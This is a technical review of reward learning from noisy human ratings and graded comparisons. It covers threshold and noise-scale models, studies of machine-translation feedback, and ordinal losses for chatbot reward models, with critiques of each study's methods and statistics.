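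R4 also tolerated simulated errors better than RbRL. In a double-pendulum balancing task, its developers moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of the ratings altered did about as well as RbRL with 10% altered. This kind of error is easy for R4 to handle, because moves up and down are equally likely and leave the average rating of most clips unchanged.

### Unnecessary thresholds or a poor threshold model?

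R4 trained each reward model on one person's ratings, and its success shows that a program can learn from such ratings without knowing where the thresholds lie. Thresholds may still be useful in other settings, such as pooling ratings from strict and lenient people, where ranking by class number would introduce errors. People in the study also used different numbers of classes, so anyone pooling their ratings would have to decide how the scales correspond.

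RbRL is also an unusually weak baseline for such a test. The R4 paper describes RbRL's class boundaries as settings that the researcher must supply, whereas White and colleagues calculate them from the ratings. It doesn't state which boundaries or what value of k it used for RbRL. If k was too high, each altered rating would have counted as strong evidence, which could explain why RbRL collapsed with 10% errors. If k was held fixed while the number of classes changed, that could explain why RbRL's results depended on the number of classes and R4's did not.

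The theoretical argument against RbRL has the same limitation. R4's developers prove that the person's true reward function may not minimise RbRL's loss, because RbRL prefers certain positions within a class. But the proof assumes error-free ratings and a fixed k. If people make no errors, the correct noise scale is zero and k should be infinite. As k grows, RbRL's probability for the right class approaches 100% anywhere inside the class, so the preference for certain positions disappears. With error-free ratings, counting also places the boundaries correctly, provided the predicted order is right. The problem therefore comes from assuming noise that isn't there rather than from using thresholds.

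A fairer baseline would be an ordinal model that fits each person's thresholds and noise scale while it learns the reward. The R4 study would allow this comparison, because its developers released every person's ratings with the recordings. The comparison should test how well each method predicts held-out ratings, as well as how well it trains agents. R4 gives no probabilities for individual answers, so an ordinal model could be useful for spotting careless raters or deciding what to ask next, even if both methods train equally good agents.

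### Fitting the noise level to people

RbRL's developers chose k by hand, as most researchers do with β in the Boltzmann model. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) measured how much this shortcut harms reward learning. They studied demonstrations, comparisons and "e-stops", in which a person chooses when a robot should stop. They did not study ratings, so their work covers the noise scale but not the thresholds.

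To estimate β, the researchers gave the person a known reward function and asked for feedback that followed it. For each type of feedback, they chose the β that made these answers most probable. Because the reward function is known, mistakes can only come from noise, so the calibration avoids the usual difficulty of telling a noisy person from one who cares little about the difference between options.

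The task was to cross a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with each colour worth a set number of points. In the simulations, the program fitted β to 20 answers of each type, then learned a new reward from five answers. Ghosal and colleagues compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the true β. When the simulated person was very noisy, the default did much worse than the fitted value, which did about as well as the true one. When the person was more reliable than the default implied, using the default made the learned rewards less accurate in size, but the robot behaved nearly as well.

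### Errors that count as strong evidence

The asymmetry arises because β determines how strongly one answer can contradict a reward function. Suppose a program considers two possibilities. In the first, which is correct, option A is better than B by 1 in nine comparisons and by 4 in a tenth. In the second, A and B are equally good every time. The person answers the first nine comparisons correctly, then slips and chooses B in the tenth. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability the program gives to the correct one depends on the β it assumes:

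| Assumed β | Probability of the correct reward function |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.0002% |

A β of 5 implies that a person would almost never get such an easy comparison wrong, so the program rejects the correct reward function because of one slip. If β is too low, the program gives all ten answers too little weight, and its estimate stays uncertain but still favours the correct reward function.

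Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward function falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits best whatever β the program assumes, but the printed proof leaves out part of the Boltzmann formula. If two reward functions both rate the chosen option higher, one by 1 and the other by 2, the full formula gives the answer a higher probability under the second, even when the first is correct. With error-free answers, a reward function that ranks the options the wrong way round never fits better than the true one, but the program can still misjudge the size of the difference in reward.

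A lapse rate would also reduce the effect of the slip. Suppose the program keeps β at 5 but assumes that the person answers 5% of comparisons by coin flip. The slip then has a probability of about 2.5% under the correct reward function instead of two in a billion, and the program gives the correct function a probability of 95%. For a careful person who occasionally presses the wrong button, this works far better than lowering β, which also makes the program undervalue the careful answers. Ghosal and colleagues did not test a model with lapses.

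Later simulations also favour assuming too much noise over too little. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns rewards from demonstrations, tested every combination of four true and four assumed values of β. With few demonstrations, it learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than they were. Small mistakes in the noise level may not matter much. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varied the noise in simulated comparisons, and its method learned equally well when the noise scale rose by 10% but worse when it doubled. Doubling the scale lowers a person's accuracy on a given pair from 90% to 75%.

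### When a wrong noise level does no harm

The choice of β sometimes makes no difference to what the agent does. Because the latent scale has no natural unit, a program that uses twice the true β can learn rewards half as large and find the same best behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about demonstrators who are more or less random than assumed, and it holds as long as the rescaled reward stays within the allowed range.

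Ghosal and colleagues removed this freedom by considering only reward functions of a fixed overall size. Their program couldn't shrink the rewards to account for a noisy person, so it fitted the person's mistakes by changing its estimate of which colours they liked. RbRL also fixes the size, by rescaling every batch to the range 0 to 1, which is why k affects its results. A program that can scale its rewards freely and has plenty of comparisons from one person should be less sensitive to β.

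The problem returns when a program combines answers with different noise levels. If demonstrations have a β of 0.1 and comparisons a β of 10, no single rescaling of the reward suits both. The same is true of two people with different noise levels, or one person who gets tired. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore varies β from one comparison to the next, based on the answer's predicted reliability.

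Fitting β can help even when the person's mistakes aren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who undervalued later rewards, fixated on the most intense moments, or were too optimistic about outcomes. A fitted β improved learning from demonstrations for the first two biases but not for optimism. When the simulated person had both of the first two biases, the robot lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour with the default β, 11% with the fitted one, and 5% with an exact model of the biases. A low fitted β gives biased answers less weight but does not correct the bias.

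### Asking different questions

The assumed noise level also affects which type of feedback a program requests. Ghosal and colleagues' program selected the query with the highest expected information gain, as ROIAL does when choosing gaits. Demonstrations were the most informative type for reliable people, but comparisons were better for noisy ones. A person giving a demonstration can choose from many actions, and a noisy person will often take one that reveals little about the reward. In a comparison, the program offers only two options and can select a pair that helps distinguish between the remaining possible rewards.

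In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops. A program that assumed 1 for all three asked the wrong questions, so correcting β helped most when the program was choosing what to ask. Once it asked for comparisons, assuming 1 only made it give good answers too little weight. In another simulation, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, in the same order, and the program assumed 10. It mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable type here, but trusted them far too much, so correcting β helped more when the program was interpreting the answers.

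In a test with real feedback, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the functions and used it to learn the fifth. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. The comparisons had no time limit, and people could see how many steps each route spent on each colour.

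| Feedback | Did the fitted β learn better than β = 1? | p |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Program chooses between them | Yes | 0.0001 |

The lack of a difference for comparisons agrees with the simulations, in which setting β too low did little harm. People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so a β of 1 was too low. However, the p-values may be too small, because each person contributed five of the 35 trials. If the test treated those trials as independent, as the error bars did, it overstated the evidence. The demonstrations always came first, so practice could also have contributed to the difference in noise between demonstrations and comparisons.

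β is harder to calibrate for ordinary evaluative feedback. Ghosal and colleagues could tell people how many points a red tile was worth, so comparisons required little more than arithmetic. Someone judging whether a robot moves gracefully has no point values to follow, and their noise on an assigned task may differ from their noise when they judge by their own taste. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest estimating β together with the unknown reward. Another option is to have people rate the same clips more than once, which measures their consistency without telling them what to like.

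Simulations of ratings still rely on invented noise levels. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds normal noise to ratings on a ten-point scale. The standard deviation is ten times a parameter the paper also calls β, so a larger β here means more noise. At a β of 0.1, the standard deviation is one point, slightly less than the 1.1 to 1.4 points that the repeated scores in the button study imply. The paper calls for human studies to find suitable values for each type of feedback.

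## Five-point ratings of machine translations

Users of a shopping site gave 148,000 star ratings to machine translations of about 70,000 product titles, but a translation system could not learn from them. The researchers suspected that the ratings were too unreliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, therefore collected ratings of translations and pairwise choices between the same translations under better conditions. They measured how reliable each kind of feedback was and trained a system on each.

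### Agreement between raters and with themselves

Two systems translated German versions of TED talks into English. Kreutzer and colleagues kept 400 sentences for which the two translations were similar in length but differed clearly in quality, as measured by overlap with a human translation. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Fourteen students chose the better translation in each pair or answered "no preference". Students saw a quarter of the material twice, to test whether they gave the same answers.

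The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Answers | Between raters | Of raters with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardised for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Standardised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Standardised, most disputed translations removed | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |
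| Choices, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Choices, most disputed pairs removed | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Ratings and choices were about equally reliable. People repeated their choices somewhat more consistently than their ratings, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16).

Removing disputed translations raises agreement almost by definition, so we learn little from those rows. The other filter is more informative because it selects raters by how consistent their own answers are, rather than by how much they agree with each other. Dropping the less consistent half of the raters raised agreement among the rest from 0.28 to 0.51, so careless or unsteady raters caused much of the disagreement. The filter kept half of the people who gave ratings but only about a third of those who chose between translations, so it would be unfair to compare the two formats by their agreement after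 filtering, 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for choices.

Treating alpha as a correlation gives a rough breakdown of the variance in the standardised ratings. About 28% reflects a quality that all the raters perceived. Another 12% is repeatable but specific to each rater, and includes differences in taste and threshold spacing. The remaining 60% changed from one viewing to the next because of perceptual noise, unsteady thresholds or lapses. For the eight most consistent raters, the shares are about 51%, 5% and 45%.

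### What standardising corrects

To standardise a score, Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted the rater's mean score and divided by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. Standardising removes a rater's offset (a habit of scoring high or low) and spread (a habit of using much or little of the scale). It can't change how well raters agree with themselves, because it shifts and rescales both of a rater's scores for a repeated translation in the same way.

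Unevenly spaced thresholds are a different problem. Suppose five people perceive the same three translations without error, and the quality rises by equal steps.

| Rater | Scores | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Even thresholds | 2, 3, 4 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Lenient | 3, 4, 5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Uses the whole scale | 1, 3, 5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Reserves high scores for the best | 1, 2, 5 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |
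| Reserves low scores for the worst | 1, 4, 5 | −1.37, 0.39, 0.98 |

Standardising makes the first three raters' scores identical. The last two raters' scores for the middle translation still differ by 0.78 standard deviations, although they perceive it identically. Correcting this requires estimating each threshold separately, as an ordinal model does. STEADY, the filter for robot trainers' scores, also adapts to each person's average but doesn't estimate the spacing of their thresholds.

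Standardising also gives careless raters too much influence. Someone who clicks at random gets the same spread of scores as a careful rater. If half of the variance in a person's scores is noise, dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the real differences between translations to 71% of what an error-free rater's scores would show.

The method also assumes that everyone judges equally good translations. A shopping-site user who happens to see bad translations would look strict, and standardising their scores would erase a real difference in quality. With only a few scores per user, the mean and standard deviation are also unreliable, though statistical pooling across raters can make such corrections more stable.

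Pairwise choices avoid the offset, but people can still differ in how readily they answer "no preference". Kreutzer and colleagues note that they could not normalise these differences, and that a tie does not show whether the translations are both good or both bad.

### Training a translator on the answers

Kreutzer and colleagues trained a neural network, the reward estimator, on each kind of answer to score new translations. For ratings, the network predicted the average standardised score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For choices, they used the Bradley-Terry model to fit the network's scores to the share of people who preferred each translation. Because 800 translations are very few for training, they added 90,000 translations of other texts, with automatic scores in place of human ones.

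The researchers tested the estimators on 1,314 new translations by correlating the predictions with the number of edits each translation needed to match a human translation. Better translations need fewer edits, so a stronger negative correlation is better.

| Source of the answers | Estimator trained on ratings | Estimator trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated from automatic scores | −0.257 | −0.131 |
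| All human raters | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Most consistent human raters | −0.234 | −0.126 |

The same gap between ratings and choices appears with simulated answers, which contain no human error, so human unreliability cannot be the main cause. This weakens Kreutzer and colleagues' interpretation of the gap as evidence that reliable feedback is easier to learn from. The test may favour ratings because it ranks translations of different sentences together. Each choice was between two translations of the same sentence, so the choices contain no information about whether a translation of one sentence is better than a translation of another.

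Removing inconsistent raters hardly mattered because the estimators learned from averages. If everyone judged every translation, the reliability of an average over n people is

nα / (1 + (n − 1)α),

where α is the agreement between raters. This gives 0.86 for all 16 raters and 0.89 for the best eight. For choices it falls from 0.81 with all 14 people to 0.76 with the best five, because the filter removes so many. The estimators' correlations moved in the same directions, although such small changes could be chance. A project that collects only one rating per translation can't rely on averaging in this way, so careless raters would do more harm there.

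In the last step, a system trained on general text learned to translate the talks. It produced five translations of a sentence, the estimator scored them, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely. The next table shows translation quality in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feedback used for training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 27.0 |
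| Human ratings, without an estimator | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on human choices | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on human ratings | 28.1 |
| Estimator trained on the most consistent raters | 28.1 |
| Estimator trained on simulated ratings | 28.2 |
| Exact simulated score for every translation | 32.5 |

The estimator helped more than the ratings alone because it could score translations that nobody had rated. Replacing human ratings with error-free simulated ones added only 0.1 points, whereas scoring every new translation exactly added more than 4. The system was therefore limited far more by the small number of rated translations than by noise in the ratings. Some of the gain may also come from the 90,000 automatic scores.

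### Coarse, noisy and harsh scores

A year earlier, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested which flaws in ratings harm training most. They used an automatic score s between 0 and 1 as the true quality of a translation, distorted it in one of three ways, and trained a translation system on the distorted scores. The system translated TED talks into English from German or Chinese and received one score for each of about 165,000 sentences.

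| Distortion | Score the system received | Effect on the improvement from training |
|---|---|---|
| Coarseness | round(gs) / g, which has g + 1 levels | None with six or more levels. Fewer levels reduced it, but even two still helped |
| Variance | s plus normal noise with variance λσ(s)² | None at about a fifth of human variance. About 30% smaller at the full human level |
| Harshness | s to the power ρ | At most 10% smaller for most values. Up to 35% smaller at ρ = 4 |

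Only the noise curve σ(s) came from people. Nguyen and colleagues fitted it to crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translated sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100,

σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 if s is below 50, and 67 − 0.67s otherwise.

The standard deviation is about 32 points for a middling translation and close to zero at either end of the scale. Setting λ to 1 reproduces the human noise. The curve describes how far individual ratings lie from a translation's average, so it combines each rater's perceptual noise with lasting differences in strictness and taste. The simulation redraws all of this variation for every score. Standardising real ratings could remove some of the variance if the raters were known.

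The simulated rater is harsh when ρ is above 1 and lenient when it is below 1. This skew did little harm because it never changes which of two translations scores higher. At ρ = 2, for example, scores of 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.09 and 0.25. The learning algorithm also subtracts the score it predicts, so generally low scores do not matter. But noise can reverse the order of two translations, and the system rarely gets a second score for the same translation that could correct the error.

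Nguyen and colleagues studied each distortion separately, but harshness could do much more harm on a coarse scale. With ρ = 4 and six levels, every translation with a true score below 0.56 would receive a zero. The systems had already learned from human translations, and they averaged 0.38 for German and 0.33 for Chinese before they received any scores, so most of their translations would receive the same score of zero.

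### Choosing between finished systems

Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020) ranked the distortions differently in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*. Their program chose one of eight finished translation systems for each sentence, rather than improving a single system, and learned from a simulated user's score. The sentences came from a mixture of talks, patents and general text. They compared three methods. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the system with the best average so far and sometimes picks at random. UCB gives a bonus to systems it has seldom tried. LinUCB does the same but also considers features of the sentence, such as its length.

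| Method | Exact scores | Five levels | Noisy | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 35.0 | 37.3 | 37.5 | 33.1 |
| UCB | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 51.0 |
| LinUCB | 48.9 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 45.2 |

The figures are BLEU scores. Naradowsky and colleagues call harshness the most harmful distortion but add that the type of feedback had little effect overall.

Noise might matter less here, and harshness more, because of how the two learning problems differ. A program with only eight options tries each one many times, and the average of 400 scores with a standard deviation of 0.32 has a standard error of only 0.016. Harshness does not average out, and it can change which system has the best average. Suppose system A always earns 0.4 and system B alternates between 0.1 and 0.6, averaging 0.35. A harsh rater with ρ = 2 squares the scores, which gives A an average of 0.16 and B an average of 0.185,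 so the program would prefer B, the worse and more erratic system.

However, the evidence for this reversal is weak. UCB did best with harsh scores, and epsilon-greedy did 2.5 points better with noisy scores than with exact ones, which suggests that chance moved the results by a few points. Naradowsky and colleagues also set their harshness parameter to 0.25 without restating the formula. In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, that value describes a lenient rater, who turns a score of 0.3 into 0.74.

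### Ratings and choices from the same people

Different groups of students gave the ratings and the choices in the translation study. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard et al., 2021), the same 100 people did both for videos of a gesturing avatar. Averages over 12 people were more reliable for choices (0.77) than for five-point ratings (0.62). This reliability measure counts differences in strictness between raters as disagreement, so standardising the ratings might have narrowed the gap. Choices also took about 6 seconds less per pair, perhaps because people could play both videos at once only when choosing. Both formats led to the same conclusions about which gesture models were better.

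Zhao, Lin and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026). They asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, including brush technique and composition, with five experts for each of three categories of painting. The experts first scored each painting from 1 to 5, and after a two-day break they compared 612 pairs per category.

The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they could consult reference paintings for every score level. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, since each group judged a different category. Standardising the scores would align their means and spreads, but it could not recover the distinctions an expert lost by giving most paintings a 1 or a 5. The experts also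 differed in their choices, with the share of ties ranging from 0% to 26%.

Experts agreed more closely on the order of the paintings when they chose between them than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, was 0.80 for choices and 0.70 for ratings. Differences in how strictly the experts rated cannot explain this gap, because W depends only on order. But each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per quality and received only one rating, so the rankings from choices were based on more data. Zhao and colleagues therefore also converted the ratings into implied choices on the same pairs. Choices still had an advantage, but a smaller one, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.37 for real choices and 0.31 for implied ones.

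The experts spent a total of about 108 hours on the choices and about 7 on the ratings. Zhao and colleagues found that choices kept their advantage with equal numbers of judgements, but a comparison at equal hours would be more useful for a project with a fixed budget, which could spend the same money on many more raters and average their scores.

Choices alone also don't determine the scale's origin or unit. Zhao and colleagues held fixed the ratings of paintings on which the experts agreed, and used the choices to order the rest. Two ways of turning choices into scores then gave almost the same results, differing by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Without the fixed ratings, the difference was 0.28.

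### What a thumbs-up reveals

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, work out when each kind of answer is most useful. They model a thumbs-up as a noisy answer with a single threshold θ, and β is the inverse of the noise scale. Suppose a program expects an item to have a latent value of m, with a standard deviation of s. One answer then reduces the variance of that estimate by an average share of

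[β²s² / (1 + β²s²)] × φ(u)² / (Φ(u)Φ(−u)), with u = β(m − θ) / √(1 + β²s²),

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The next table applies the formula to the raters in their simulations, who judge 75% of items correctly, and to a rater who makes no errors.

| Expected distance above the threshold, in units of s | Chance of a thumbs-up from the 75% rater | Variance removed by the 75% rater | Variance removed by an error-free rater |
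|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32% | 64% |
| 1 | 76% | 26% | 44% |
| 2 | 92% | 15% | 13% |
| 3 | 98% | 5% | 1% |

A rating is most informative when the item is near the threshold. Far above it, a thumbs-up is almost certain and adds little information. A noisy rater is slightly more informative there than a perfect one, because the chance of a thumbs-down still depends on how good the item is. The same formula describes a comparison between two items, with the other item's value in place of θ and the uncertainty about their difference in place of s. A program can therefore set a useful threshold anywhere on the scale by comparing an item with another of similar quality. With only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, it is limited to the rater's threshold, which may be far below all the good items.

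Goldberger and Rudi tested this in simulations in which a program had to find the best few of 10 to 160 items. They set all the parameters by hand, including an accuracy of 85% for comparisons. Their program mostly asked for ratings at first, to find the promising items, and then for comparisons between those items. Using ratings alone made the loss from choosing the wrong items 1.3 to 16 times as large. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture if a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. Raising that to three times as much increased the loss by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture.

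Wrong assumptions about the threshold raised the loss fairly little. When the raters were half a standard deviation of the items' values more lenient than the program assumed, the loss was 27% higher with 80 items and 22% higher with 160 than it was for a program that knew the true threshold. The loss hardly changed with 20 items, or when the raters were stricter than assumed.

Underestimating the raters' accuracy did more harm. When raters were right on 85% of ratings and 90% of comparisons, the loss was 41% higher for 80 items and 74% higher for 160 than if the program had used their true accuracy. Good items collected several thumbs-up in a row, and the program became too confident in them and began comparing them before it had collected ratings for enough of the others. Assuming too much noise had done little harm in Ghosal and colleagues' work with a fixed set of answers, but here the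 mistake also changed which ratings and comparisons the program requested.

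## Thresholds for graded preferences between chatbot answers

Raters who compare two chatbot answers often report both which one they prefer and how much better it is. For the chatbots in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in which raters chose an answer and graded it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". A standard Bradley-Terry reward model is trained only on the choice, by minimising −ln L(D), where D is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the other and L(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic curve.

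### Grades turned into numbers by hand

Developers have changed this loss in several ways so that it depends on the grade. The last column lists the numbers from the strongest grade to the weakest.

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −ln L(D − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 or 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0 |
| Scaled loss | −m ln L(D) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p ln L(D) − (1 − p) ln L(−D) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

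Llama 2's developers tried both sets of margins. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scaled loss, and the example soft-label probabilities come from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

The margin method works like a threshold model with only a lower threshold for each grade. L(D − m) is the probability that a rater's noisy impression of the difference exceeds a threshold m, so the loss treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". It never lowers D, even if the reward model has already scored the two answers far apart. The scaled loss treats one "much better" like three choices of the same answer, which makes the order more certain but doesn't determine the size of the difference. Soft labels do determine the size, because the loss is lowest where L(D) = p, so the four probabilities correspond to reward differences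 of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

The benefits were small. In Meta's test on helpfulness, the reward model predicted 62.5% of raters' choices without margins, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Llama 2's developers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on graded comparisons from HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, each with one answer marked as correct. The model with margins and the one that ignored the grades both scored 91.5%, while the model with the scaled loss scored 92.7%.

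### Learning the thresholds from the grades

Afsharrad and colleagues use an ordinal model of the reward difference instead. With K grades in favour of each answer and a middle grade of 0 for "about equal", there are 2K + 1 grades and 2K thresholds, from ζ₋K up to ζ₋₁ and from ζ₁ up to ζK. If D is now the first answer's reward minus the second's, the probability of each grade is

P(k | D) = L(ζₖ₊₁ − D) − L(ζₖ − D) if k is above 0

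P(0 | D) = L(ζ₁ − D) − L(ζ₋₁ − D)

P(k | D) = L(ζₖ − D) − L(ζₖ₋₁ − D) if k is below 0,

with plus and minus infinity beyond the outermost thresholds. The middle interval is an indifference interval, as in the robot studies. In the symmetric version, ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ, which must hold if swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of the grade.

Suppose K is 3 and the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 (invented numbers). When D is 1, the values of L at the six thresholds are 1.8%, 7.6%, 18.2%, 37.8%, 62.2% and 88.1%. The differences between successive values give the middle row of this table.

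| D | −3 (second much better) | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 (first much better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 13% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 11% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 11% | 32% | 50% |

The methods differ most when the reward model overestimates the difference between two answers. The next table shows how strongly one grade in favour of the first answer pushes D up or down when D is 3, with the large margins.

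| Grade | Margin | Scaled loss | Soft label | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.74 |
| Better | +0.27 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| Much better | +0.50 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.50 |

When a rater marks one answer "slightly better", the threshold model shrinks the difference in reward between the two answers, while the margin and scaled methods increase it further. For the top grade, which has no upper threshold, the margin and threshold methods agree exactly because both place the boundary at 3.

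The program fits the thresholds and the reward model together. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this fit has no finite best solution if the model can put every training pair in the right interval, because scaling up all rewards and thresholds together makes the noise look smaller and always improves the fit. They therefore add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset. The method thus replaces several hand-set numbers with one, λ, which affects how noisy the raters appear.

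Afsharrad and colleagues plot the thresholds during training but do not list their final values. The inner thresholds settled before the outer ones, and with a λ of 0.1 the thresholds jumped suddenly between stable periods. Because the penalty pulls the thresholds towards zero, their size and spacing partly depend on λ, so they are not a direct measure of the raters' standards.

A second version, the all-threshold loss, adds up penalties instead of calculating probabilities. The penalty is −ln L(ζ − D) for each threshold that should lie above D and −ln L(D − ζ) for each threshold that should lie below it, so a mistake that crosses several thresholds gets a larger penalty. The printed rule for assigning thresholds to these two groups seems to contain an error, because it gives grades 0 and +1 the same loss and requires D to stay below the top threshold even for grade +3. If the code follows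 this rule, the results for this version are probably too low.

### Gains on benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which also measure how often the better answer gets the higher score. The table shows their results averaged over the six combinations of language model and dataset.

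| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |

Symmetric thresholds did best on average, but they beat all three hand-set methods in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. Every run used the same random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. A separate test suggests it is considerable. When the researchers moved three quarters of the training grades up or down by one level, the RewardBench score fell from 84.3% to 80.8%, but when they moved all the grades, the score was 84.6%. Moving more grades should not raise the score, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

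The symmetric version scored higher than the asymmetric one, which Afsharrad and colleagues interpret as evidence that people's preferences are symmetric. But training difficulties or chance could explain the gap equally well, since the asymmetric version can reproduce any symmetric solution and its three extra thresholds are unlikely to cause much overfitting with thousands of comparisons. A better test would compare how well the two versions predict new grades.

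These gains have been shown only for reward models, not for chatbots trained with them. Afsharrad and colleagues describe how to use thresholds in direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they did not test this method. Wang and colleagues did train a chatbot, which scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. The reward model they used had learned from ordinary ratings as well as graded comparisons, so the score doesn't show what the grades contributed.

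Predicting preference grades more accurately may not always improve a chatbot. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly to identify the best one. But the sizes of the rewards matter when training weighs them against a penalty for departing from the original chatbot, as Llama 2's training did.

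### Fitting the thresholds afterwards

To test whether the thresholds must be learned together with the rewards, Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the hand-set methods. They used the models to predict the grades of 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs. The last row is an estimate for a program that always predicts 0, based on the grade distribution that Wang and colleagues report.

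| Method | Mean error in grades | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric thresholds learned jointly | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Always 0 (estimate) | 1.4 | 22% | 55% |

Joint learning clearly did best, but all three alternatives did worse than always predicting 0, which suggests a problem with how the thresholds were fitted. The later fit adjusted the thresholds but kept the noise scale at 1. If a finished model's rewards are too far apart for that much noise, moving the thresholds cannot correct the mismatch. The fit also used the pairs on which the reward models had trained, where reward differences are often larger than on new pairs. A fairer test would also fit the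 noise scale and use separate data for the fitting.

The jointly trained model also overfitted, as it predicted 60.2% of the training grades exactly. On HelpSteer3, it predicted about 55% of validation grades exactly and 85% within one grade.

Afsharrad and colleagues report another advantage over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When their model preferred the wrong answer on RewardBench, that answer's reward was too high by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for the ordinary model. These figures do not show that their model was less confident in its mistakes, because the penalty on thresholds keeps all of its rewards small. Dividing each model's average error by its typical reward difference on correctly ordered pairs would make the comparison fairer.

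### A middle grade that no rater gave

The ordinal model treats grade 0 as "about equal", but HelpSteer2's raters could not give that answer. Wang and colleagues left it out so that people would look harder for differences. Three to five raters usually graded each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar grades and rounded the result. They discarded pairs if those three grades spanned more than two points. With three grades, a 0 therefore means that two raters called one answer slightly better and the third called the other slightly better.

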